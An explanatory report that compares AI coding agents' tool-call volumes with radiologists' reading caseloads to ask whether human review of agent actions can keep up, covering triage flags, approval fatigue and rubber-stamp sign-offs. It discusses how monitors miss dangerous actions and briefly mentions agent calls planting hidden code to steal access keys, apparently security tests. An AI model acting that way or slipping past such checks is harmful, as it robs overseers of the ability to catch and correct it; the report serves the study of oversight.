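# Agent action volume and professional review caseloads: whether human oversight can keep up

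## What is being compared

AI agents are AI systems that can act as well as answer questions. Given a task, an agent runs commands, edits files, looks things up or sends messages until it finishes or gets stuck. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious, and the usual remedy is human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, step into or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Whether people can provide enough of it depends partly on volume and speed, because agents act fast and run in large numbers, while people read slowly. Professions that check things for a living reached the limits of careful reading long before agents existed, and radiology is the obvious one to compare.

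A radiologist reading a scan looks at the images, compares them with the patient's earlier ones, dictates the findings, proofreads the text and signs. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* treats the final report as the definitive record of the examination and reserves interpretation for physicians. The signature should therefore mean that a qualified person looked at the images, but the act of signing doesn't guarantee it. The College accepts electronic and even rubber-stamp signatures if access to the device is secure. Under the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), one radiologist may sign a report that another dictated, but the report should make that clear.

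Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web shop charges the wrong tax. The agent searches the code for the tax calculation, opens a handful of files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error message, changes the lines again, reruns the tests and saves the result to the project's history. One sentence from the developer can easily lead to dozens of commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Agents in those sessions tended to start by reading and searching, then moved on to edits and builds, and they used their tools about 110 times per session on average.

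The radiologist makes one considered judgement and signs once, while the developer has many of the agent's small, mostly dull steps to review. The developer may check every step, a few of them, or only the finished code.

### Units of work and units of attention

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an easy-to-apply definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which is usually the smallest unit researchers use to count what agents do, and sometimes the only one available. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same piece of work.

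Many tool calls change nothing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a drone. The stakes of using action tools vary considerably. Stein's examples range from testing software, where the stakes are low, through building websites to executing financial trades. The type of command does not always show whether a call changes anything. For example, Baumann and colleagues' category of file commands includes both listing a folder's contents and deleting a file. Here, "action" therefore means any tool call, including harmless lookups, except where the wording limits it to calls that change something. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. These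 seem to be rare (0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample).

A session is all the tool calls an agent makes on one task. The user may correct the agent or add requests many times during a session.

On the human side, a caseload is the number of cases a professional reviews in a given time, for instance scans per day. A scan is a bigger thing than a tool call, so 50 scans and 50 tool calls do not represent the same amount of work. The review budget is the total human time available for checking, which is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each can give. Coverage is the share of all actions that a person reviews. The budget puts a ceiling on it:

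coverage ≤ review budget ÷ (number of actions × time per review)

Suppose two reviewers each spend six hours a day checking agents' actions. If a proper check takes one minute, they can check 720 actions a day between them. If the agents take 7,200 actions a day, coverage cannot exceed 10%. Adding reviewers or reducing the number of actions would raise coverage. Spending six seconds on each action would raise it to 100%, but that is too little time for a proper check.

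That last figure would be of little use on its own. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and without these approval becomes largely a formality. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) describes an extreme case. Over eight months a radiologist signed more than 70,000 reports, but computer records showed fewer than 5,900 viewings of the images. Assistants who were not qualified to interpret scans had looked at most of the rest. The radiologist was sentenced to four and a half years in prison for fraud, so the case is no guide to what ordinary radiologists do. It does show that signatures can outnumber checks by nearly twelve to one while the paperwork still indicates full coverage.

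Honest reviewers can also gradually lose the capacity to scrutinise work they remain responsible for. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* describes how this can happen to clinicians who verify AI-written clinical notes. The study does not establish a point at which verification stops working, and it cannot show whether tired verifiers produce unsafe notes.

### Before, during and after

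A person can check an action before the agent takes it, while the agent is working, or afterward. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call these times ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post, and describe the human as in the loop, on the loop or after the loop.

When actions are checked beforehand, the agent shows the command it is about to run and waits for the reviewer's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default. This is the strongest of the checks, since an action that the reviewer refuses never happens. It also takes the most time, because the agent sits idle while it waits and the person has to answer every request. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this leads to approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

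A radiologist's signature on a draft is a check of this kind. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes the usual arrangement, in which radiologists review and edit AI output before it enters the patient's official record.

Several of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) put effort into setting limits before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others wrote a plan with the agent or split a large task into small ones whose results they could test separately. These measures reduce the number of decisions people have to make later, but they don't involve reviewing a particular command and deciding whether it should run.

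The second possibility is that the agent proceeds without asking while a person follows the log, ready to stop it. This only works if the person understands what the agent is doing and can react before the damage is done. Manheim and Homewood point out that some machinery, such as a car's fuel injection, runs too fast for a person to intervene. Code poses a different difficulty, because even developers actively working on a complex system often do not understand what a given change will do.

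Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed rarely watched agents in real time. Most glanced at the log if they looked at all, and one reported that redirecting an agent mid-task did not work, so the only remedy was to stop it and start over. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and quick. Anthropic's data point somewhat the other way. As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but people also interrupt an agent because it is slow. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, mostly within one company, so neither source establishes how closely developers watch their agents.

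The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They read through the changed lines, run tests, and sometimes have another AI model check them. They review more thoroughly when more is at stake. One developer reads and approves every line of code that will join a larger system, while another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review after the fact cannot prevent a failure by itself, and Manheim and Homewood argue that it can repair one only if someone detects the failure and can then reverse it or at least limit the harm. Banks can sometimes detect and reverse a fraudulent payment, but an email sent to the wrong customer may be easy to detect and impossible to reverse.

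Radiology has a version of this last check. A physician may begin treating a patient based on a preliminary report, before the final report exists. If the two reports differ significantly, the American College of Radiology wants the treating physician told as soon as possible.

### Sorting a thousand actions

Reviewers who cannot check every action can use triage, which means sorting actions so that people review only those that look risky or important. An automatic check usually does the sorting, and it marks possibly dangerous actions with a flag.

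Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 harmless. The automatic check flags 8 of the dangerous actions and 99 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that are flagged, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that are not flagged, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, here 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%.

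That last number is low, even though the check catches 80% of dangerous actions and clears 90% of harmless ones, because harmless actions are so common that a tenth of them far outnumber the dangerous ones it catches. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same error rates would lower precision to about 0.8%, or one real danger in roughly 126 flags. Rarity may also make reviewers less accurate, since people tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

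Triage still cuts the reviewer's work from almost 17 hours to under two, at a minute per action, because only 107 of the 1,000 actions are flagged for review. Coverage is 10.7%, and a reviewer who handles every flag correctly stops eight of the ten dangerous actions, because the other two are never flagged.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that passes five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that passes five hundred. In the paper's account, the second guard does worse, contrary to what most people would expect, because the routine cases use up the attention that the dangerous one needed. The result comes from a model of a tiring reviewer, and nobody has yet tested the two guards with real reviewers. But the principle that flagging more is not always safer follows from the limit on reviewers' attention.

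Whether an action is "dangerous" is also often a matter of judgment, though the table presents it as a fact. For the same paper, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand for risk, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With agreement that moderate, a measured error rate depends partly on whose labels are used to score the check.

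### The inference and the two answers

The argument examined here starts from licensed professionals such as radiologists. They have long training, personal responsibility and caseloads that look modest beside an agent's log, yet some of them already sign off work without checking it. People who oversee AI agents face far more items, which arrive faster, so according to the argument they must do worse, and their approval can offer little protection. This is an a fortiori argument, based on the premise that whatever makes review fail under a light load must make it fail all the more under a heavy one.

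People who accept something like this conclusion tend to say that human oversight of agents is becoming infeasible. Legal scholars have focused on responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of agents' actions exceed the span of control of the person legally responsible for them, and that the strain already appears where one person oversees a single agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It calls effective oversight difficult at superhuman speed and scale, and adds that even where oversight works, it reduces the autonomy that made the agent useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting condition "oversight saturation", in which approval becomes a reflex, possibly long before any visible failure. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference covered by Fortune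 (2026), "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops."

The opposing answer is that people should review only selected actions, and that trying to read everything is a mistake. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing the agent only where human judgement would change the outcome. Anthropic likewise holds that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and advises regulators against requiring approval of every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also accepts that automatic checks and limits on what agents may do can handle much of the work, leaving people to focus on the decisions that could do the most harm.

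Both sides can accept that most actions will go unread, but they disagree about whether anything can choose the right ones to read. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that AI agents set to monitor other agents run the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that detecting a problem does not by itself prevent it. A defender of selection can reply that pausing before a high-risk action does prevent the problem, provided that the sorting recognises the action as high-risk. In the example of 1,000 actions, the sorting missed two high-risk actions.

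## How much a professional can review in a day

No rule fixes how many scans a radiologist may read in a day. The quotas people cite come from professional advice, staffing plans and pay schemes, and none of them marks the point at which careful reading breaks down. A few researchers have looked for that point by studying whether radiologists who read more scans make more mistakes.

### Advice, averages and targets

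*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) cites the main national guidelines on how many CT and MRI examinations a radiologist should read. In 2012 Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended up to six an hour, or up to two if they were complex. In 2022 the Japanese College of Radiology recommended up to four an hour. The American College of Radiology had issued no official guideline aimed at reducing errors.

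The RCR's *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) replaced the British figure with the average output that a department can expect from one radiologist in a four-hour session. The RCR says this average is neither a minimum nor a maximum, and that nobody should use it to manage an individual or argue a legal case.

| Examination | Reports expected in four hours | Average minutes per report, 9am to 5pm | Average minutes per report, paid per item |
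|---|---|---|---|
| CT, one body part | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| CT, two body parts | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| CT, three body parts | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| CT, four body parts | 6 | 18 | 14 |
| MRI, one body part | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| MRI, two body parts | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| MRI, three body parts | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Plain X-ray, one body part | 80 | | |

The times come from hospitals in the East Midlands of England, where software recorded how long 187 radiologists took between opening a report for editing and verifying it. During normal hours, they averaged 15 minutes on a CT scan of one body part. When they read scans in their own time for a fee per scan, the average fell to seven minutes. The faster reports weren't necessarily worse. The paid scans were non-urgent, and radiologists can usually read those with fewer interruptions. The RCR also notes that a person's natural reading speed is poorly related to accuracy.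 But the data cover only speed, so the 15-minute average doesn't establish how long radiologists should spend on a scan.

Two four-hour sessions would come to 32 simple CT scans a day, or 12 scans covering four body parts each. Few radiologists spend a whole day that way, because they also carry out procedures, teach, and discuss patients with other doctors. A 2004 Dutch survey cited by the RCR found that reporting took up only about 30% of radiologists' time. Interruptions also reduce the time available for review. On-call radiologists at one American hospital received an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift and spent 108 minutes on them. Counting every hour on shift as an hour of review would therefore greatly overestimate how much a professional can review.

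In the United States, the pressure comes from payment. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, assigns each medical service "relative value units", and practices often use the totals to measure productivity. The radiologists Muroff and Berlin put the output of a radiologist in private practice at 13,000 to 15,000 units a year. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis is worth 1.82 units. A radiologist who read only these scans and took eight weeks' holiday would need to read about 35 a day to reach 14,000 units. That number was not derived from a study of errors, and it is slightly more than the Japanese maximum would allow in an eight-hour day.

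A legal cap would be stronger than any of these. US law limits how many cervical smear slides laboratory staff can screen, but no such cap applies to the scans American radiologists read.

### More images in every scan

Radiologists' workload has grown faster than the number of examinations because each examination contains more images. In *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) counted every CT and MRI examination and image at the Mayo Clinic between 1999 and 2010. Yearly examinations rose by 75%, from 84,409 to 147,336, while yearly images rose tenfold, from 9.3 million to 94.3 million. After adjusting for staffing, the number of images per radiologist per minute rose from 2.9 to 16.1, or one every three to four seconds throughout an eight-hour day.

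The growth came from the number of images per examination, which averaged about 110 in 1999 and about 640 in 2010 (total images divided by total examinations). The published rates imply that each radiologist read about a dozen examinations a day in both years. A manager who counted only finished reports would have seen a stable workload, even though the number of images per radiologist had grown more than fivefold.

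Neither the number of images nor the number of tool calls is a good measure of effort. Radiologists scroll through a stack of images much as one watches a film, and they look directly at only parts of it. The number of images also depends on how thinly the software slices the scan. One-millimetre slices produce five times as many images as five-millimetre slices of the same anatomy. The number of tool calls varies in a similar way, since an agent can make the same change to a program in three calls or in thirty.

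Newer figures than Mayo's also show growth, but they measure total demand, and the load on each radiologist also depends on hiring. According to Boyes Turner's *workforce census warns UK has insufficient radiologists*, a law firm's summary of an RCR staffing survey, CT and MRI examinations in the UK grew by 8% in 2024. A third of the scans were unscheduled and came from emergency settings, and England has a target of reporting emergency departments' scans within four hours. In the United States, Dr. Larson told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that departments had little slack even before the recent surge in volume. They first expected radiologists to work harder, sometimes for extra pay, but "we've hit the limits of that approach", Larson said.

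### Errors on busy shifts

Ivanovic and colleagues studied how accuracy changes as the number of scans rises. They used the quality records of neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and spine, at one large US academic medical centre from 2014 to 2020. On every clinical shift, a computer gave the radiologist three randomly chosen examinations to review and score. When a score indicated a disagreement with the original report, two colleagues or the whole division met to agree on a final score. The records also included errors identified through corrections added to reports. They contained 643 errors among more than 250,000 examinations, or 2.36 per 1,000, and 92% of the errors were clinically significant.

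The researchers then searched for the shift sizes that best separated low error rates from high ones. They did this three times, splitting the shifts into two, three and four groups.

| Split | Examinations per shift | Detected errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 26 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 |
| Three groups | 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| | 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 |
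| Four groups | 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| | 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 |

The lower rate on shifts of 91 or more examinations is based on very few shifts, and Ivanovic and colleagues do not conclude that such long lists are safe. They recommend a limit of between 19 and 26 examinations per shift. That is two to three an hour over a nine-hour day, which is stricter than the Japanese guideline.

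Some of the paper's percentages are wrong. It reports that the error rate was "226% higher" on shifts of 67 to 90 examinations than on shifts of 19 or fewer, but the rates were 3.03 and 1.34, a difference of 126%. Those rates also come from two different ways of grouping the shifts. When the shifts are split into four groups, the rate on shifts of 67 to 90 was 91% higher than on shifts of 24 or fewer. The paper makes a similar mistake when it estimates that a limit of 19 examinations per shift could cut errors by 57%, because a fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is a cut of 43%. Even so, a near doubling of errors would matter a lot if volume were the cause.

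The study can't settle that, because it looks back at ordinary shifts that differed in many ways besides volume. It also missed most errors. Other research puts major errors in radiology at 2% to 6% of examinations, more than eight times the rate detected here, and nobody knows whether the missed errors followed the same pattern. The researchers also chose the group boundaries that gave the sharpest statistical contrast in these data, which tends to exaggerate differences, and there is no reason to think the twentieth scan marks a real threshold.

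Ivanovic and colleagues also did not adjust for shift length or case difficulty. Thirty scans in six hours is twice the pace of thirty in twelve. They suspect that busy shifts contained more simple scans, such as normal head CTs. If so, the real effect of volume may be larger than the measured one, because simple scans should produce fewer errors. Their earlier work at the same centre also found that volume influenced errors most, while years of experience and trainee involvement made no difference. All of these findings come from 16 specialists in one division, so they may not apply to general radiologists elsewhere.

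If 76 scans arrived in a day, one radiologist reading all of them would make about 0.23 detected errors at the study's rates, and four radiologists reading 19 each would make about 0.10 in total. The department would avoid one detected error roughly every eight days, using 24 extra shifts to do so. The true benefit would probably be greater, since most errors go undetected and a missed brain haemorrhage can kill. But the department would need three more neuroradiologists for every one it has on such a day.

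Most other evidence also links faster review to more errors. Hanna and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations from a practice that reads scans remotely. Radiologists averaged 13 examinations an hour on shifts with a significant error and 11 on shifts without one. Part of that gap arises because a shift with more examinations has more chances to include an error, but among the shifts with errors, higher volumes also went with higher error rates. Errors were most frequent about nine hours into a shift.

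An experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Radiologists who read at twice their usual speed averaged 3.2 major misses in 12 studies, up from 1.2 at their normal speed. Only five radiologists took part, and one missed less when going faster.

However, a 2018 study cited by the RCR found that radiologists made more discrepancies during less busy sessions, defined as those with fewer than 24 reports. The study also found more discrepancies at night, so the less busy sessions may have been night sessions.

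### Whether to set a limit

Frank Lexa, chief medical officer of the American College of Radiology's leadership institute, thinks there is enough evidence to justify limiting radiologists' workloads. Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits* reports that he has called for national rules that would cap shifts at 10 hours and set an hourly maximum depending on the type of case. He cites radiologists' health as well as patient safety. One analysis found that on-call workloads had risen by nearly 300% in 15 years, and Lexa warns that exhausted doctors become ill and leave their colleagues with even more to read.

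Opponents of compulsory limits accept that accuracy must fall at some workload, but they argue that nobody has measured where this happens and that the point probably varies too much for a single rule. In laboratory tests, radiologists noticed obvious cancers on chest X-rays almost every time, even when they saw the image for only a quarter of a second, but sometimes missed subtle cancers however long they looked. Some radiologists are fast and accurate, and some slow ones are no more accurate than their colleagues. Fatigue also affects people differently. In a study of 32 newly qualified radiologists, most made more errors at night than during the day, but 10 made fewer.

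Forcing people to slow down might not help much either. The findings that trainees added towards the end of searching an image were more likely to be false alarms than real abnormalities. If every radiologist reads fewer scans an hour, either the working day gets longer, which would conflict with a cap on shifts, or some scans wait, and a patient whose scan goes unread for two days is also at risk.

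Medicine has tried a limit of this sort. In 1989, after the death of a young patient, Libby Zion, New York State restricted trainee doctors to 80 hours of work a week. Bertrand Bell, the physician who led the state commission behind the rule, later admitted that he had worked out the number informally "on my porch". Trainees slept more and were less tired under such rules, but a meta-analysis found no consistent benefit to patients.

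Lexa also wants the limits to rest on data, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to do until better data exist. The opponents seem right that the existing studies cannot justify a specific number. Ivanovic and colleagues show an average tendency across a group, from which nobody can work out how many scans a particular radiologist can read safely on a particular day. But having no limit is not necessarily the cautious choice, because payment and demand will set the workload if evidence does not.

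Some hospitals have a second radiologist independently read certain high-risk types of scan. If errors are random, the second reader is unlikely to miss the same abnormality as the first. Hospitals that do this tend to be selective because reading every scan twice would roughly double the work, and American insurers do not pay for the second reading.

Without an agreed standard, lawyers have argued about reading times case by case. In a 2020 malpractice case, a radiologist missed a subdural haematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and the skull. Subpoenaed keystroke records showed that the radiologist had spent six minutes and 27 seconds on a CT examination of the head and neck. The patient's lawyer calculated that this was half a second per image and argued that the reading was careless. The case settled for about $2 million, so no court decided whether the reading was too short.

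Half a second per image is not far from normal practice. The average CT examination at the Mayo Clinic contained 679 images in 2010. A radiologist who reads 35 of those in a seven-hour day has about one second for each image, without allowing for phone calls. But the radiologists in the East Midlands took 16 minutes on average over a CT scan of two body parts, including the time to write the report. Six and a half minutes looks hasty compared with the East Midlands average, but fairly ordinary compared with the pace calculated from the Mayo Clinic figure.

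### Signing without reading

Some professionals sign off on cases faster than expertise can explain. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 article by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong for the news organisation ProPublica, describes an example at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the test or procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's own list did not pair the two, the system marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did this without opening the patients' files.

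Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At one minute per claim, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company says PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that nobody loses treatment because of it, since the check happens after the patient has received care. A patient whose claim Cigna refuses may still have to pay the bill.

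The Cigna case is weak evidence about how many claims a doctor can review well because, by ProPublica's account, the doctors were not trying to review them. The process required a doctor's signature but did not require the doctor to read anything first. More doctors or shorter shifts would not have changed that. The radiologist in Atlanta who signed tens of thousands of unread reports was breaking the law, whereas signing in batches was company procedure at Cigna.

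Patients challenged the legality of that procedure in a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

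## How many actions agents take, and how many a person checks

Agent software records every tool call, so anyone with the log can easily count an agent's actions, but outsiders rarely see those logs. Most public figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which study their own products and staff. Some of these figures are in tool calls, and others are in hours, words or dollars. Figures on how many actions a person checks are scarcer and harder to interpret.

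### Calls in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of one user prompt and everything the agent did in response. The agent took around ten actions per turn on average, and sometimes more than 100, and wrote about 2,400 words per turn. That works out to roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words in a typical session.

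Smaller collections of logs give higher counts. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026) summarises a study in which Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich examined 355,942 tool calls from real developers' sessions.

| Collection | Sessions | Tool calls per session |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | about 400,000 | about 40 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 5,851 | about 61 |
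| SWE-chat | almost 18,000 | about 110 |

Part of the difference probably comes from how the figures were calculated. A few very long sessions pull a simple average well above the typical session, whereas the figure of 40 comes from multiplying a typical four turns by ten actions per turn. The users differ too, since SWE-chat recorded open-source developers and Anthropic's sample also includes managers, lawyers and salespeople.

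Agents take more actions per prompt for users who understand the task better. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, and prompts from novices led to about five actions and 600 words, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. The users best able to review an agent's work therefore have more of it to review per prompt. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user kept control of how to do the work.

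None of these figures is an hourly rate. Anthropic's earlier study, from February 2026, found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Ten actions in that time suggests that an agent takes several actions a minute while it is working. The exact result, about 13 a minute, is less reliable because it divides an average from one sample by a median from another. A developer running four agents at once faces the combined actions of all four.

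All 400,000 sessions were interactive, meaning a person was typing prompts. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. A person is least likely to be watching those sessions.

### Whole laboratories

The published totals for whole organisations measure agents' working time or the cost of running them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In Anthropic's research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Both ratios exclude agents that run entirely on their own, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 notes in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

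OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports a lower ratio for its own research organisation of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. OpenAI and Anthropic may count agent time differently, so the gap between 3.1 and 19 is weak evidence that Anthropic's researchers rely more on agents.

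*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports the cost of OpenAI researchers' agent use at list prices. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By November the median had reached $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 a day.

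Nobody can convert these sums into a number of actions, because an agent might reason at length before running a single command, which would cost more than dozens of quick file lookups, and switching to a more expensive model raises the bill without adding any actions. Still, a fourfold rise in about three months suggests that agents are doing a lot more, especially since other measures had also been rising. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* tracked the amount of text its staff generated with agents and chatbots combined. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Some of those multiples are large because people started from very little. For example, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the beginning of 2026.

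Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the estimate starts from the average output length per session and covers only reading. Checking would take longer, because a reviewer also has to open files, compare figures and sometimes rerun the work.

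Agents spend a lot of time waiting for people. According to the Korean summary, waiting for human input takes up about 80% of the time in interactive sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead gives that figure as the share of delays caused by agents waiting for a person. Hochstein's account fits the Korean summary better, since it describes agents as spending more time waiting than working.

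In either version, human attention already limits how much interactive agents get done. That is partly reassuring, because a waiting agent does nothing that anyone needs to check. But the person who comes back to it may type the next instruction without looking at the last ten actions. Having several idle agents also gives people a reason to answer faster, or to change the settings so the agents stop asking.

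### Tools that change things

The number of actions agents take matters more when those actions change things than when agents mostly read files. Stein's study suggests that use has shifted towards action tools, which make such changes. The study covers 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

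"Use" here means downloads. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers, and Stein could match 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download counts. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether an agent called its tools or which ones it called. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

The 65% could overstate how often agents change things. Action tools make up only 36% of all published tools, so a smaller number of popular packages accounts for much of their share. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Stein counts a mouse click as an action, but an agent may click through a website only to read it.

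Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Stein singles out financial transactions as an area where potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast.

### Human involvement in a million calls

Anthropic's February study comes closest to measuring how often a person is involved. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. Anthropic then used Claude to assess, from each call and its context, how complex the task was, whether a human seemed to be involved and whether anyone could undo the action. The figures on working time and interruptions come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish.

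About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, which could be a limit on their permissions rather than a person. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

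The 73% figure does not measure the share of actions that a person checks, because someone can take part in a conversation with an agent without reading the commands it runs. Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates may also miss some human review, because a customer's staff may check the agent's work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

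Human involvement falls as tasks get harder, and this trend is more informative than the overall percentage, provided Claude made similar mistakes on easy and hard tasks. Anthropic suggests that involvement falls because approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Neither reason implies that complex work is safer to leave unsupervised.

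The low share of irreversible actions supports having people review only a selection. In this sample, about 8,000 calls were irreversible and about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement. The most important number is how many calls were in both groups, which the two percentages don't show. It would be about 2,200 if irreversible calls were as likely as other calls to have no human involvement, but it could be close to zero if customers had set up their agents to ask before doing anything irreversible.

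Two limits of the study also affect which calls it counts as dangerous. Claude judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking calls. Anthropic also cannot tell real actions from simulated ones. One of the riskiest groups of calls planted hidden code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes many of these were security tests. Similarly, a financial trade in the data may never have gone through.

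The sample is drawn from calls rather than customers, so a coding agent that edits files all day counts for far more than one that sends a single important email. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls. All of the calls went through one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before much of the growth that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported among their own staff.

### From approving to interrupting

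A turn in Claude Code ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. A long turn shows how long an agent can go without needing anything from its user, though the user may still be watching.

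Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval, which means it never stops for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

People interrupt the agent in 9% of turns, or about one in 11. At ten actions per turn, that would be about one interruption per 110 actions, although the two figures come from different samples. Many interruptions look like supervision. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

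Some users may switch to auto-approval mainly because they never liked the default setting, rather than because they trust the agent. The experienced group also includes only people who kept using the product, and they presumably had better results than those who gave up.

Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At OpenAI, in roughly the first half of 2026, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These interventions usually help the agent succeed, but they don't mean that anyone checked its other actions.

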